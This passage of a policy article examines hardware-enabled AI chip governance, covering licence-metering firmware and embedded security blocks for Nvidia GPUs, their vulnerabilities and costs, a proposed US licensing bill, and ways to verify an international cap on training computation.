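5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

The licence has no calendar date, so the chip does not need to know what day it is. A "30-day licence" covers 30 days of running at a certain clock speed. An owner who halved that speed could make the licence last 60 days but would get no more computation from it.

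Petrie chose to measure the allowance in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Running time is enough for a regulator who only wants to switch chips on or off. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them for signs of tampering and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed.

Memory is a bigger difficulty. A chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence, because saving it would require protected, rewritable memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with 30-day licences but only 100 days with daily ones. Each restart would also use up a fuse, because it would require a new licence.

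In his alternative, the chip generates a request containing random data every time it starts, and the regulator signs it. The chip no longer needs a record of old licences, but the owner has to wait for the regulator's answer after every restart.

### 10,000 chips after renewal stops

Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs around the clock, each with a 30-day licence. The expiry dates are evenly spread, so about 333 GPUs need a new licence each day. The regulator then stops issuing them. For the first 30 days, the number still running after t days is

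N(t) = 10,000 × (1 − t/30)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the company had also stored one spare 30-day licence for each GPU.

| Days since renewal stopped | GPUs running, no spare licences | GPUs running, one spare each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 6,667 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 0 | 6,667 |
| 50 | 0 | 3,333 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

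Without spares, the company still gets 150,000 GPU-days after the regulator's decision, half what it would have had over the same 30 days with renewals. With spares, it gets 450,000. A training run that needed all 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted on the first day, but the company could restart it on the remaining GPUs.

Petrie wants chips to hold several licences so that a late renewal does not interrupt honest users. Because owners could stockpile licences, he also proposes that regulators issue more only after attestation reports show that an owner has used its earlier ones. A regulator has to choose between avoiding interruptions and preventing stockpiling. With seven-day licences and no spares, it could stop every GPU within a week by withholding renewals, but failing to process renewals for a week would also stop them all.

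### Persuading owners to install it

Manufacturers could load the licensing firmware onto new chips and set the rollback protection in the factory. Restricting chips already sold is harder, because their owners would have to install the update themselves. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners by law, or that the US Commerce Department make the update a condition of easy approval for future purchases. Manufacturers could also make the update a condition of the warranty. An attestation report would show that the owner had installed the update and that the chip would no longer accept older firmware, though Nvidia might have to add this information to the report.

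These incentives would do little about GPUs already smuggled into China, because their owners neither expect a warranty nor apply to the Commerce Department. The firmware could make future smuggling less rewarding, but it would probably never reach most of the smuggled chips already there.

Petrie leaves open who would grant licences but argues that the manufacturer should not, because it has a conflict of interest and might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The manufacturer could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. The owner of an isolated data centre could collect its chips' identity numbers and apply by email.

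### What Nvidia's present chips lack

Petrie believes the H100 may already have the essential features. He quotes an Nvidia brief for one version, the H100 NVL, that describes a separate security device called the CEC. The CEC authenticates the firmware in the card's read-only memory before the GPU may start from it. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation among the device's functions.

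This is clearer evidence of rollback protection than Nvidia's warnings about returning Hopper servers to old firmware, but it is not conclusive. The quoted passage concerns firmware stored on the card, but the host driver loads GSP-RM from the computer's disk at each start. If Nvidia put the licence check in GSP-RM, the rollback protection would have to cover that file too. Petrie also notes that the brief leaves unclear how much protected memory is free for recording licences.

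| Requirement | Present on the H100? |
|---|---|
| Run only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Yes |
| Refuse older signed firmware | Yes for firmware on the card, according to the brief; unclear for GSP-RM |
| Identify each chip | Yes, through its unique device key |
| Verify a regulator's signature | The chip already verifies signatures; Nvidia would have to add the regulator's key to the firmware |
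| Remember which licences it has used | Unclear, but a fresh request at each start could replace the record |
| Count use in a way the owner cannot alter | The chip has clocks, but Nvidia documents no protected meter |
| Know the date | Nvidia documents no trusted clock; a licence counted in cycles does not need one |
| Halt when the allowance runs out | Nvidia documents no such function; new firmware could probably add it |
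| Resist an owner with a laboratory | No; Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100 protects against |

New firmware could fill several of these gaps but could do little about the last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that security features already common on chips would have to be "unusually secure" for this kind of purpose, and that governments might need to replace chips that fall short. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. It also lists cost and the time needed to reach mass production among the remaining questions.

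### The security record

Nvidia's signature checks have had serious flaws. In November 2021 the company disclosed a vulnerability in an internal microcontroller that could let a user with elevated privileges produce code that the chip treats as valid (NIST, *CVE-2021-23201 Detail*, 2021). A related flaw could give such a user access to protected information (NIST, *CVE-2021-23219*). The first flaw affects the Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing generations and several Tegra chips, but not Ampere (MITRE, *CVE-2021-23201*). Gu and colleagues found more limited leaks in the H100's confidential mode.

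NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) advises customers to give administrative access only to people they trust. This can help a company keep out intruders, but it doesn't help a regulator enforce a licence, because the administrator is the owner the licence is meant to restrain.

The disclosure came seven years after Nvidia announced the signature requirement, and by then four generations of GPUs had the flaw. Yet nouveau, a volunteer driver project, still cannot generally change the clock speeds of the first three, so a disclosed flaw does not give every owner a convenient way around a restriction. Someone with 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would have far more money than nouveau to spend on finding a way around it.

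### Thousands of small off-switches

In the firmware design, an attacker needs to defeat only one licence check or one meter to unlock a chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers such single points of failure too vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. He still thinks firmware is the fastest way to start, but for new chips he proposes thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, spread among the circuits that do the computing.

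Each block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to whoever grants the licences.
3. That authority signs a licence for each number and returns it.
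4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

An old licence is useless because the block accepts only a licence issued for its latest random number. The numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. The block stores only the public key, so opening the chip would not help an owner forge a licence. One of the RISC-V processors on Nvidia's chips could carry the messages, and its firmware would not need to be secure, because a forged licence would fail the signature check in the block.

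To use an unlicensed chip, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the computing circuits beside them. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion and good hardware engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case, since it might also influence their design or know of cryptographic weaknesses.

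His estimate of the cost is in chip area. A compact circuit for verifying signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, the share of an H100's 80 billion transistors would be

10,000 × 40,000 / (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5%

Petrie gives no price and reports no prototype. The blocks' small area is also a poor measure of the work needed to add them. Engineers would have to fit them into the chip's layout without slowing the chip down, and auditors would have to confirm that no useful computation could bypass them. Petrie expects that chip companies would need to do a substantial share of the work themselves. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

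Operators of isolated data centres may also object to sending out the random numbers, because random data is hard to tell from encrypted secrets. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kB, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte numbers would produce about 160 kB. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so an isolated site could not then resume work until someone had carried the new numbers out and the licences back.

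Using many blocks protects well against physical attacks, because an attacker must repeat the attack on each block. But if the design contained a mistake, 10,000 identical blocks would all share it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in one chip, including some that use different cryptography or none at all.

### Software against hardware

Rohlf (2024), a critic of both the CNAS and RAND reports, compares these schemes with the systems that stop people from copying films and games. He accepts that firmware is cheaper than special hardware and easier to change, but worries that a state could extract and study the firmware, or steal the source code, until it found a flaw that worked on every chip. A check in hardware is harder to defeat, but it is difficult to correct and takes up room that could hold more computing cores. Rohlf thinks a state that could buy plenty of chips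 to practise on could usually overcome the difficulties of a physical attack.

He proposes a useful test, which is whether the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If an attack costs D to develop and c to carry out on each chip, then unlocking n chips costs

C = D + n × c

Suppose developing a way to bypass the licence check costs $10 million. If the bypass relies on a software flaw, reusing it costs almost nothing, so unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $1,000 each, and unlocking more would lower the cost per chip further. If each chip also needed $20,000 of laboratory work, unlocking 10,000 would cost $210 million, or $21,000 each, and the cost per chip could never fall below $20,000.

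Petrie concedes that his firmware design is not fully secure, but argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He adds that the firmware could be used while manufacturers develop more secure hardware, and that the regulator could keep the same licences and approval process when that hardware arrived. To find software flaws early, he wants outside researchers to attack the design and manufacturers to pay rewards for the flaws they find.

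This reply is fair when the opponent is a smuggler, but Rohlf has the better argument when it is a state, because the reply deals mainly with physical attacks and the 2021 flaw shows that Nvidia's software protection can fail across several generations at once. Supporters often point to Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones, which a later CNAS report (2024) called "highly reliable". Rohlf agrees that it has held up well, but expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to invest much more than people who want to unlock a phone.

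Rohlf also points out that correcting a flaw is difficult when the chips are in an adversary's hands. Expiring licences offer a partial remedy, because a regulator could refuse to renew a licence until the chip's attestation report showed the corrected firmware. But an owner who had already used the flaw to switch off the licence check would no longer need renewals.

### Lawful users whose chips stop

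A licensing system can also halt the GPUs of users who have done nothing wrong. The company in the example needs about 333 renewals a day, so if one renewal in 1,000 failed, a GPU would halt about every three days. Because the GPUs in a large training run work in step, one halted GPU could hold up thousands of others. Failures at that rate are plausible, since Nvidia's virtual-GPU licensing has stopped working after some routine driver upgrades.

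Spare licences are the obvious protection, but they would delay the cut-off. In his 2025 paper, Petrie suggests licences that last several days, which would give an operator who lost its network connection time to use a satellite link or carry the files on a storage device. He expects chip designers to prevent faults in the blocks with the methods they use for other standard circuits. Those methods work well but don't prevent every fault, and one built into the silicon would be much harder to repair than one in a driver.

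Neither design has the gradual restrictions of Nvidia's virtual-GPU licences. A regulator could ask for something similar, such as a week at half speed, but an owner it wanted to stop would also get that week of use.

Losing the signing key would be worse than any of these failures. If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy, nobody could issue new licences, and every chip with embedded blocks would stop permanently when its allowance ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

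### A stolen licence key

Someone who stole the regulator's private key could forge licences for every chip that accepted it. Like Foster, Petrie would split the power to sign. He would require several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. He would also keep the key in specialised hardware.

If the regulator's private key were stolen, the firmware design would let Nvidia issue a version with a new public key and use rollback protection to retire the old one. That would work only on chips whose owners installed the update, and an owner with forged licences would have a strong reason not to. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it. A theft would therefore affect those chips permanently, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches.

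In the firmware design, Nvidia's signing key is as valuable as the licence key. A thief or dishonest employee with access to it could sign firmware that omits the licence check. Splitting the licence key among ten governments would not prevent this, because the chip would never check for a licence.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

Customers may prefer chips that nobody else can stop. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* predicted that no sensible country would give a foreign government so much control over its infrastructure. Rohlf argues that licensing offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power, and he notes that China is investing heavily in making its own chips. That goes too far, because an adversary that has to use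 slower or scarcer chips is still at a disadvantage, although licensing will protect less as the alternatives improve.

Supporters reply that without licensing, buyers would often get no American chips. CNAS argued in its January report that controls built into chips could reduce the need for broad export bans, which hurt American manufacturers. Its December report added that narrower restrictions would give foreign companies less reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. Petrie thinks Nvidia might accept licensing in return for permission to sell to customers that export rules now exclude. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would instead reward secure designs by keeping the present rules for them and tightening the rules for less secure chips.

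A chip that stops without a licence is a good offer to a company that cannot buy an H100 today. A company in France or Japan can already buy one, so it would get the same chip with an added way to fail. Even excluded buyers may refuse, since Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 over a kill switch that nobody had shown to exist. CSIS, discussing the milder requirements of the Chip Security Act, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Licensing would strain that trust more than a location check would, because the product would openly include a way to stop the chip.

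### Foster's plan for 2027

Congressman Bill Foster has wanted compulsory licences since at least May 2025. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a chip would not run at all without an active licence, and the bill is expected early in 2027.

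A check that happens only when a chip connects to a network would not affect a data centre kept offline, whereas Petrie's designs would stop the chip wherever it was. Neither report explains how long a licence would last, who would grant it or whether the rule would apply to chips already sold.

Foster says the Megaspeed scandal has increased his colleagues' support for pressing companies to verify where their chips are. Making chips stop without a licence goes considerably further. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Nvidia's position in Congress is weaker now, and in December 2026 lawmakers cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for the next defence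 bill.

If Foster's bill passed in 2027, Petrie's timetable suggests that licensing firmware could be ready about a year later. He cites an estimate of two to four years for a hardware version, so the first such chips would arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

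## Using the same machinery to verify a treaty

Foster's bill would give one government power over chips that American companies design. A treaty between rival states is harder to enforce, because each side would have to check data centres that the other controls, and each might gain by cheating.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for a treaty of this kind. Seven rely on inspectors who visit data centres and seven on a register of where chips are, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chips themselves.

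### What each side would need to know

| What the parties need to know | What an H100 can contribute now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | A unique key that proves a chip is genuine | A total, which has to come from factories and sales records |
| Where the chips are | A key that could sign replies in a delay-based check | A service that uses it; Nvidia's does not support attestation on Hopper |
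| Whether the chips worked together on one training run | Nothing that Nvidia documents | A record of which chips exchanged data |
| How much the chips computed | Nothing that Nvidia documents | A meter that survives restarts and that the owner cannot alter |

The H100's firmware and attestation can help identify chips that a state chooses to declare, but Nvidia's documentation describes no lasting record of what those chips did.

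### A cap of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. In training it achieves only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, one chip performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²¹

operations in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). The cap therefore equals about 97,000 chip-months. A developer could reach it with 97,000 H100s in one month, 32,000 in three months or 8,100 in a year.

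To detect a breach from firmware records alone, inspectors would need each chip to keep:

- its identity, so that they can tell whose record they are reading
- a count of the operations it performed
- a list of the chips it exchanged data with, so that they can add up the counts for one run
- a fingerprint of the model it was training, so that they can recognise a run that stops and resumes later
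- a record of its running time without gaps, since a chip with ten missing days could have spent them on a secret run

Running time can't replace the count of operations. A developer that somehow ran its chips at full speed would reach the cap in 39,000 chip-months. If the firmware recorded only that a run took 50,000 chip-months, inspectors could not tell whether the run had used half the permitted operations or exceeded the cap by 28%.

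### Split runs and undeclared chips

A developer could divide the training of one model among ten sites, each with 9,700 H100s. The sites would each work on different data and regularly average their results. After a month, each site would truthfully report 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the cap.

The list of connected chips should reveal this, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and colleagues, describes a way around it. The developer could tamper with a few devices and use them to carry the averaged results between sites, while every other chip accurately reports only its local connections. This takes much less work than tampering with all 97,000. Methods for training across distant sites are also improving, so the sites may need to exchange less data in future.

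Using undeclared chips is a simpler way to cheat, because inspectors never ask for their records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre holding the 8,100 chips that could reach the cap in a year would use less than that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models require less computation. They are more optimistic about new chips, because so few factories can make them that inspectors could track each chip from production onwards.

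Chips that stop working without a licence would help with hidden sites, but only if manufacturers had built in the licence check before the chips disappeared.

### Shavit's sampling scheme of 2023

An early proposal used firmware to record what a chip had been training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, based it on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models are spread over many chips, so each chip holds a share of the weights. The scheme works like this:

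1. At random times, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage. If the times were predictable, the owner could swap in false weights beforehand.
2. The firmware hashes the copy and saves the hash where the owner cannot change it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
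5. The owner supplies the weights that match each hash and the transcript that produced them. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun short parts of the training and check that the results roughly agree.

The physical inspection matters because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signature checks and attestation, as Shavit accepts. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see.

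Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a run continues for 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations after passing the permitted limit. (Weights saved before that point prove nothing, since the owner might have stopped in time.) At full speed, this takes 49,000 H100s for 30 days. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold evidence by the end. In a world with 10 million chips, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

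(49,000 / 10,000,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0047

and the chance of finding at least one such chip among n is

1 − (1 − 0.0047)ⁿ

which reaches 90% at about 490 chips. Repeating this every month would take about 6,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors would be enough. For smaller runs, of 10²⁵ operations on faster chips, he estimated 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021.

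These figures assume that the register is complete. Inspectors who choose only from declared chips will never pick one in a hidden building, however many they examine.

Shavit also left open the hard problem of recognising a false transcript. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods that rerun parts of a training run. He suggested that owners commit to their training data before they know which weights the firmware will save. But in some forms of reinforcement learning the data does not exist yet, because the model produces it during training.

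The firmware would also have to find the weights in a chip's memory and distinguish training from, say, climate modelling. Until it could, Shavit would exempt some chips.

He expected chipmakers to sign only firmware that kept these records, and cited Nvidia's mining limiter as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging, because Nvidia itself signed a driver that removed the limiter.

### Meters and limits on connected chips

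O'Gara and colleagues wrote their 2025 report after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Besides location checks and offline licences, they discuss two mechanisms that could supply the records the H100 lacks.

The first is a meter, in a protected part of the chip, that signs its own readings. It could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or traffic between chips. An owner might tamper with the meter or add pointless calculations to disguise training. Confidential computing could go further by letting a developer prove, for example, that it had left certain data out of a training run, without revealing the rest. The researchers do not know how to do this reliably when only some of the GPUs in a run handle the data.

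The other mechanism limits how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could build chips into a fixed group with fast links within the group and only slow links outside it. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of its neighbours and block connections beyond a set number, a limit that a regulator could change. If the limit were 1,000 H100s and groups could not exchange results, a run of 97,000 chip-months would take about eight years.

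Encryption could enforce such a limit because a chip without the right key could not read the other chips' traffic. Blackwell GPUs can already encrypt traffic between them, but Nvidia uses the keys to protect customers' data and has not documented using them to enforce a limit.

Each chip can detect only its own connections, not the size of the whole cluster. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the owner runs it. Chips also fail regularly in large clusters, so a fixed group would need a secure way to accept replacements. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms that work on existing chips especially valuable, because the number of chips without them keeps growing.

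### Nvidia's keys and a rival government

Suppose Nvidia added all these records to its firmware, and the two states were the United States and China. A Chinese inspector reading a report from an American data centre would have to trust Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia could, perhaps under secret orders from its government, sign firmware that counted only half the operations, and every signature on the reports would still be valid. Shavit mentions the risk of a chipmaker and a chip owner colluding in this way.

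The United States could place more trust in reports from Nvidia chips in China. But the Chinese government would want to know what else the firmware reported and whether it could stop the chips, the same concerns it had about the H20. If Chinese data centres used Chinese chips, the United States would have the same reasons to distrust them.

Neither side could settle the matter by studying current chips. Even Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100's security, could not determine which processor produces the attestation report.

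*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, gives further reasons for doubt. The hardware-security specialists they interviewed often recommended putting security functions in a separate, simple part of the chip. Baker and colleagues criticize Nvidia for relying on the GSP, which has many other jobs. This is a little unfair to the H100, whose FSP handles secure boot. But GSP-RM would be the obvious place for records of use, and it is a very large program. Baker and colleagues also point out that individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security hardware of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student defeated an Intel security module with a laptop.

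If the flaw were in the silicon, the parties might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Open code, matching builds and shared keys

Nvidia could publish the source code of GSP-RM or show it to inspectors from both sides. The inspectors could then look for a false meter or a hidden stop command. But a deliberate weakness in such a large program can be very hard to spot. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice.

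Reading the source code would not prove that the chips run it. Reproducible builds address part of this problem, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A Chinese laboratory could compile the approved code, hash the result and compare it with the hash in a chip's attestation report. But the chip produces that report, and a chip with a hidden flaw could report the right hash while running different code. To rule that out, inspectors would have to take some chips apart and compare their circuits with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the unsolved research problems.

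The parties could also share control of the signing keys, as Petrie proposes for licences. If ten states held keys and a chip required seven signatures, Nvidia and the US government could not change the firmware alone. However, any four states could block an urgent security fix.

Current GPUs cannot fully support shared control, because they would still accept firmware signed only by Nvidia. New chips would need the requirement for seven signatures built into their read-only code.

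### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, would move the checking from Nvidia's firmware to a separate "guarantee processor". *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each GPU in an enclosure with one of these processors, whose design and firmware anyone could inspect. All data entering or leaving the GPU would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt or block it. Under the treaty, the processor could add up a training run's operations and stop the run at 10²⁶.

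If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a wipe of the secret keys inside, so the chip could no longer sign reports. The 2024 design would also destroy the GPU. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes that optional, which seems wise, because in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, one false alarm per GPU every hundred years would still mean about two a week. Engineers would also have to cool the sealed GPUs and find a way to repair them.

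Several parties would have to sign each firmware update, and the owner could compile it from source code. The processor might block the GPU unless the firmware was updated every three months. To keep states from using updates to impose ever stricter rules, Petrie and colleagues would let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. The processor would not contact anyone without the owner's permission, so it could work in an isolated data centre.

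States that refused to trust a common design could each supply their own processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. They suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. It also calls for a reliable clock, which the documented Ampere start-up process lacks.

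Inspectors would test finished devices at random. If they thoroughly examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. A year-long secret run would need 8,100 such devices, and the chance of finding at least one of them would be over 99.9%. Sampling offers much less protection against the theft of a finished model, because a single compromised device may be enough. It also cannot detect tampering that happens after delivery.

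FlexHEG addresses the objection to Nvidia's keys better than the other remedies, but nobody has shown that it can withstand tampering by a government laboratory. In 2024 its designers were building a prototype from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, and said it would not meet all their security requirements. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing protective enclosures may be too weak and that engineers cannot verify physical defences as rigorously as software. The millions of GPUs sold without enclosures would also remain in use.

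### Watching the chips from outside

Baker and colleagues argue for separate devices that monitor GPUs without relying on the chips' own security. Both states could inspect these devices, make them in factories they trust and attach them to chips already in use. Their designers could also keep them simple, whereas GPU designers have to balance security against speed.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the work the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for this purpose, but it does not address undeclared chips. Engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most closely guarded hardware in the cluster to capture all the traffic between GPUs. Inspectors would also learn little from encrypted traffic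 unless the owner shared the keys.

Sensors that measure electricity are easier to add. They can show that a GPU is working harder than its declared job requires, and perhaps what kind of work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an H200, a later Hopper GPU, during training, ordinary use of finished models and other programs. The tests included training hidden inside work declared as ordinary use, the kind of cheating a treaty inspector would look for. A real inspector would have to check thousands of GPUs while their owner tried to disguise the signal.

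External measurements are also less exact than a meter on the chip. If sensors on two million GPUs left 5% of the work unexplained, that work would equal the output of 100,000 GPUs, enough to reach the cap in a month. One sensor per GPU would reduce the error but might require millions of devices. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external checks to work best while dangerous models still require a lot of computation.

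Verification would combine these devices with checks on the chips, interviews, protection for whistleblowers and national intelligence. OpenAI credited 287 people for their work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a government hiding a project of that size would have to keep everyone involved quiet. Automation may reduce the number of people needed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the necessary research cannot be rushed and has to begin early. In the meantime, a treaty could rely on a crude but dependable remedy if inspectors at a declared data centre had doubts they could not resolve. Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down the whole site as a last resort, which works regardless of who signed the firmware because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point.
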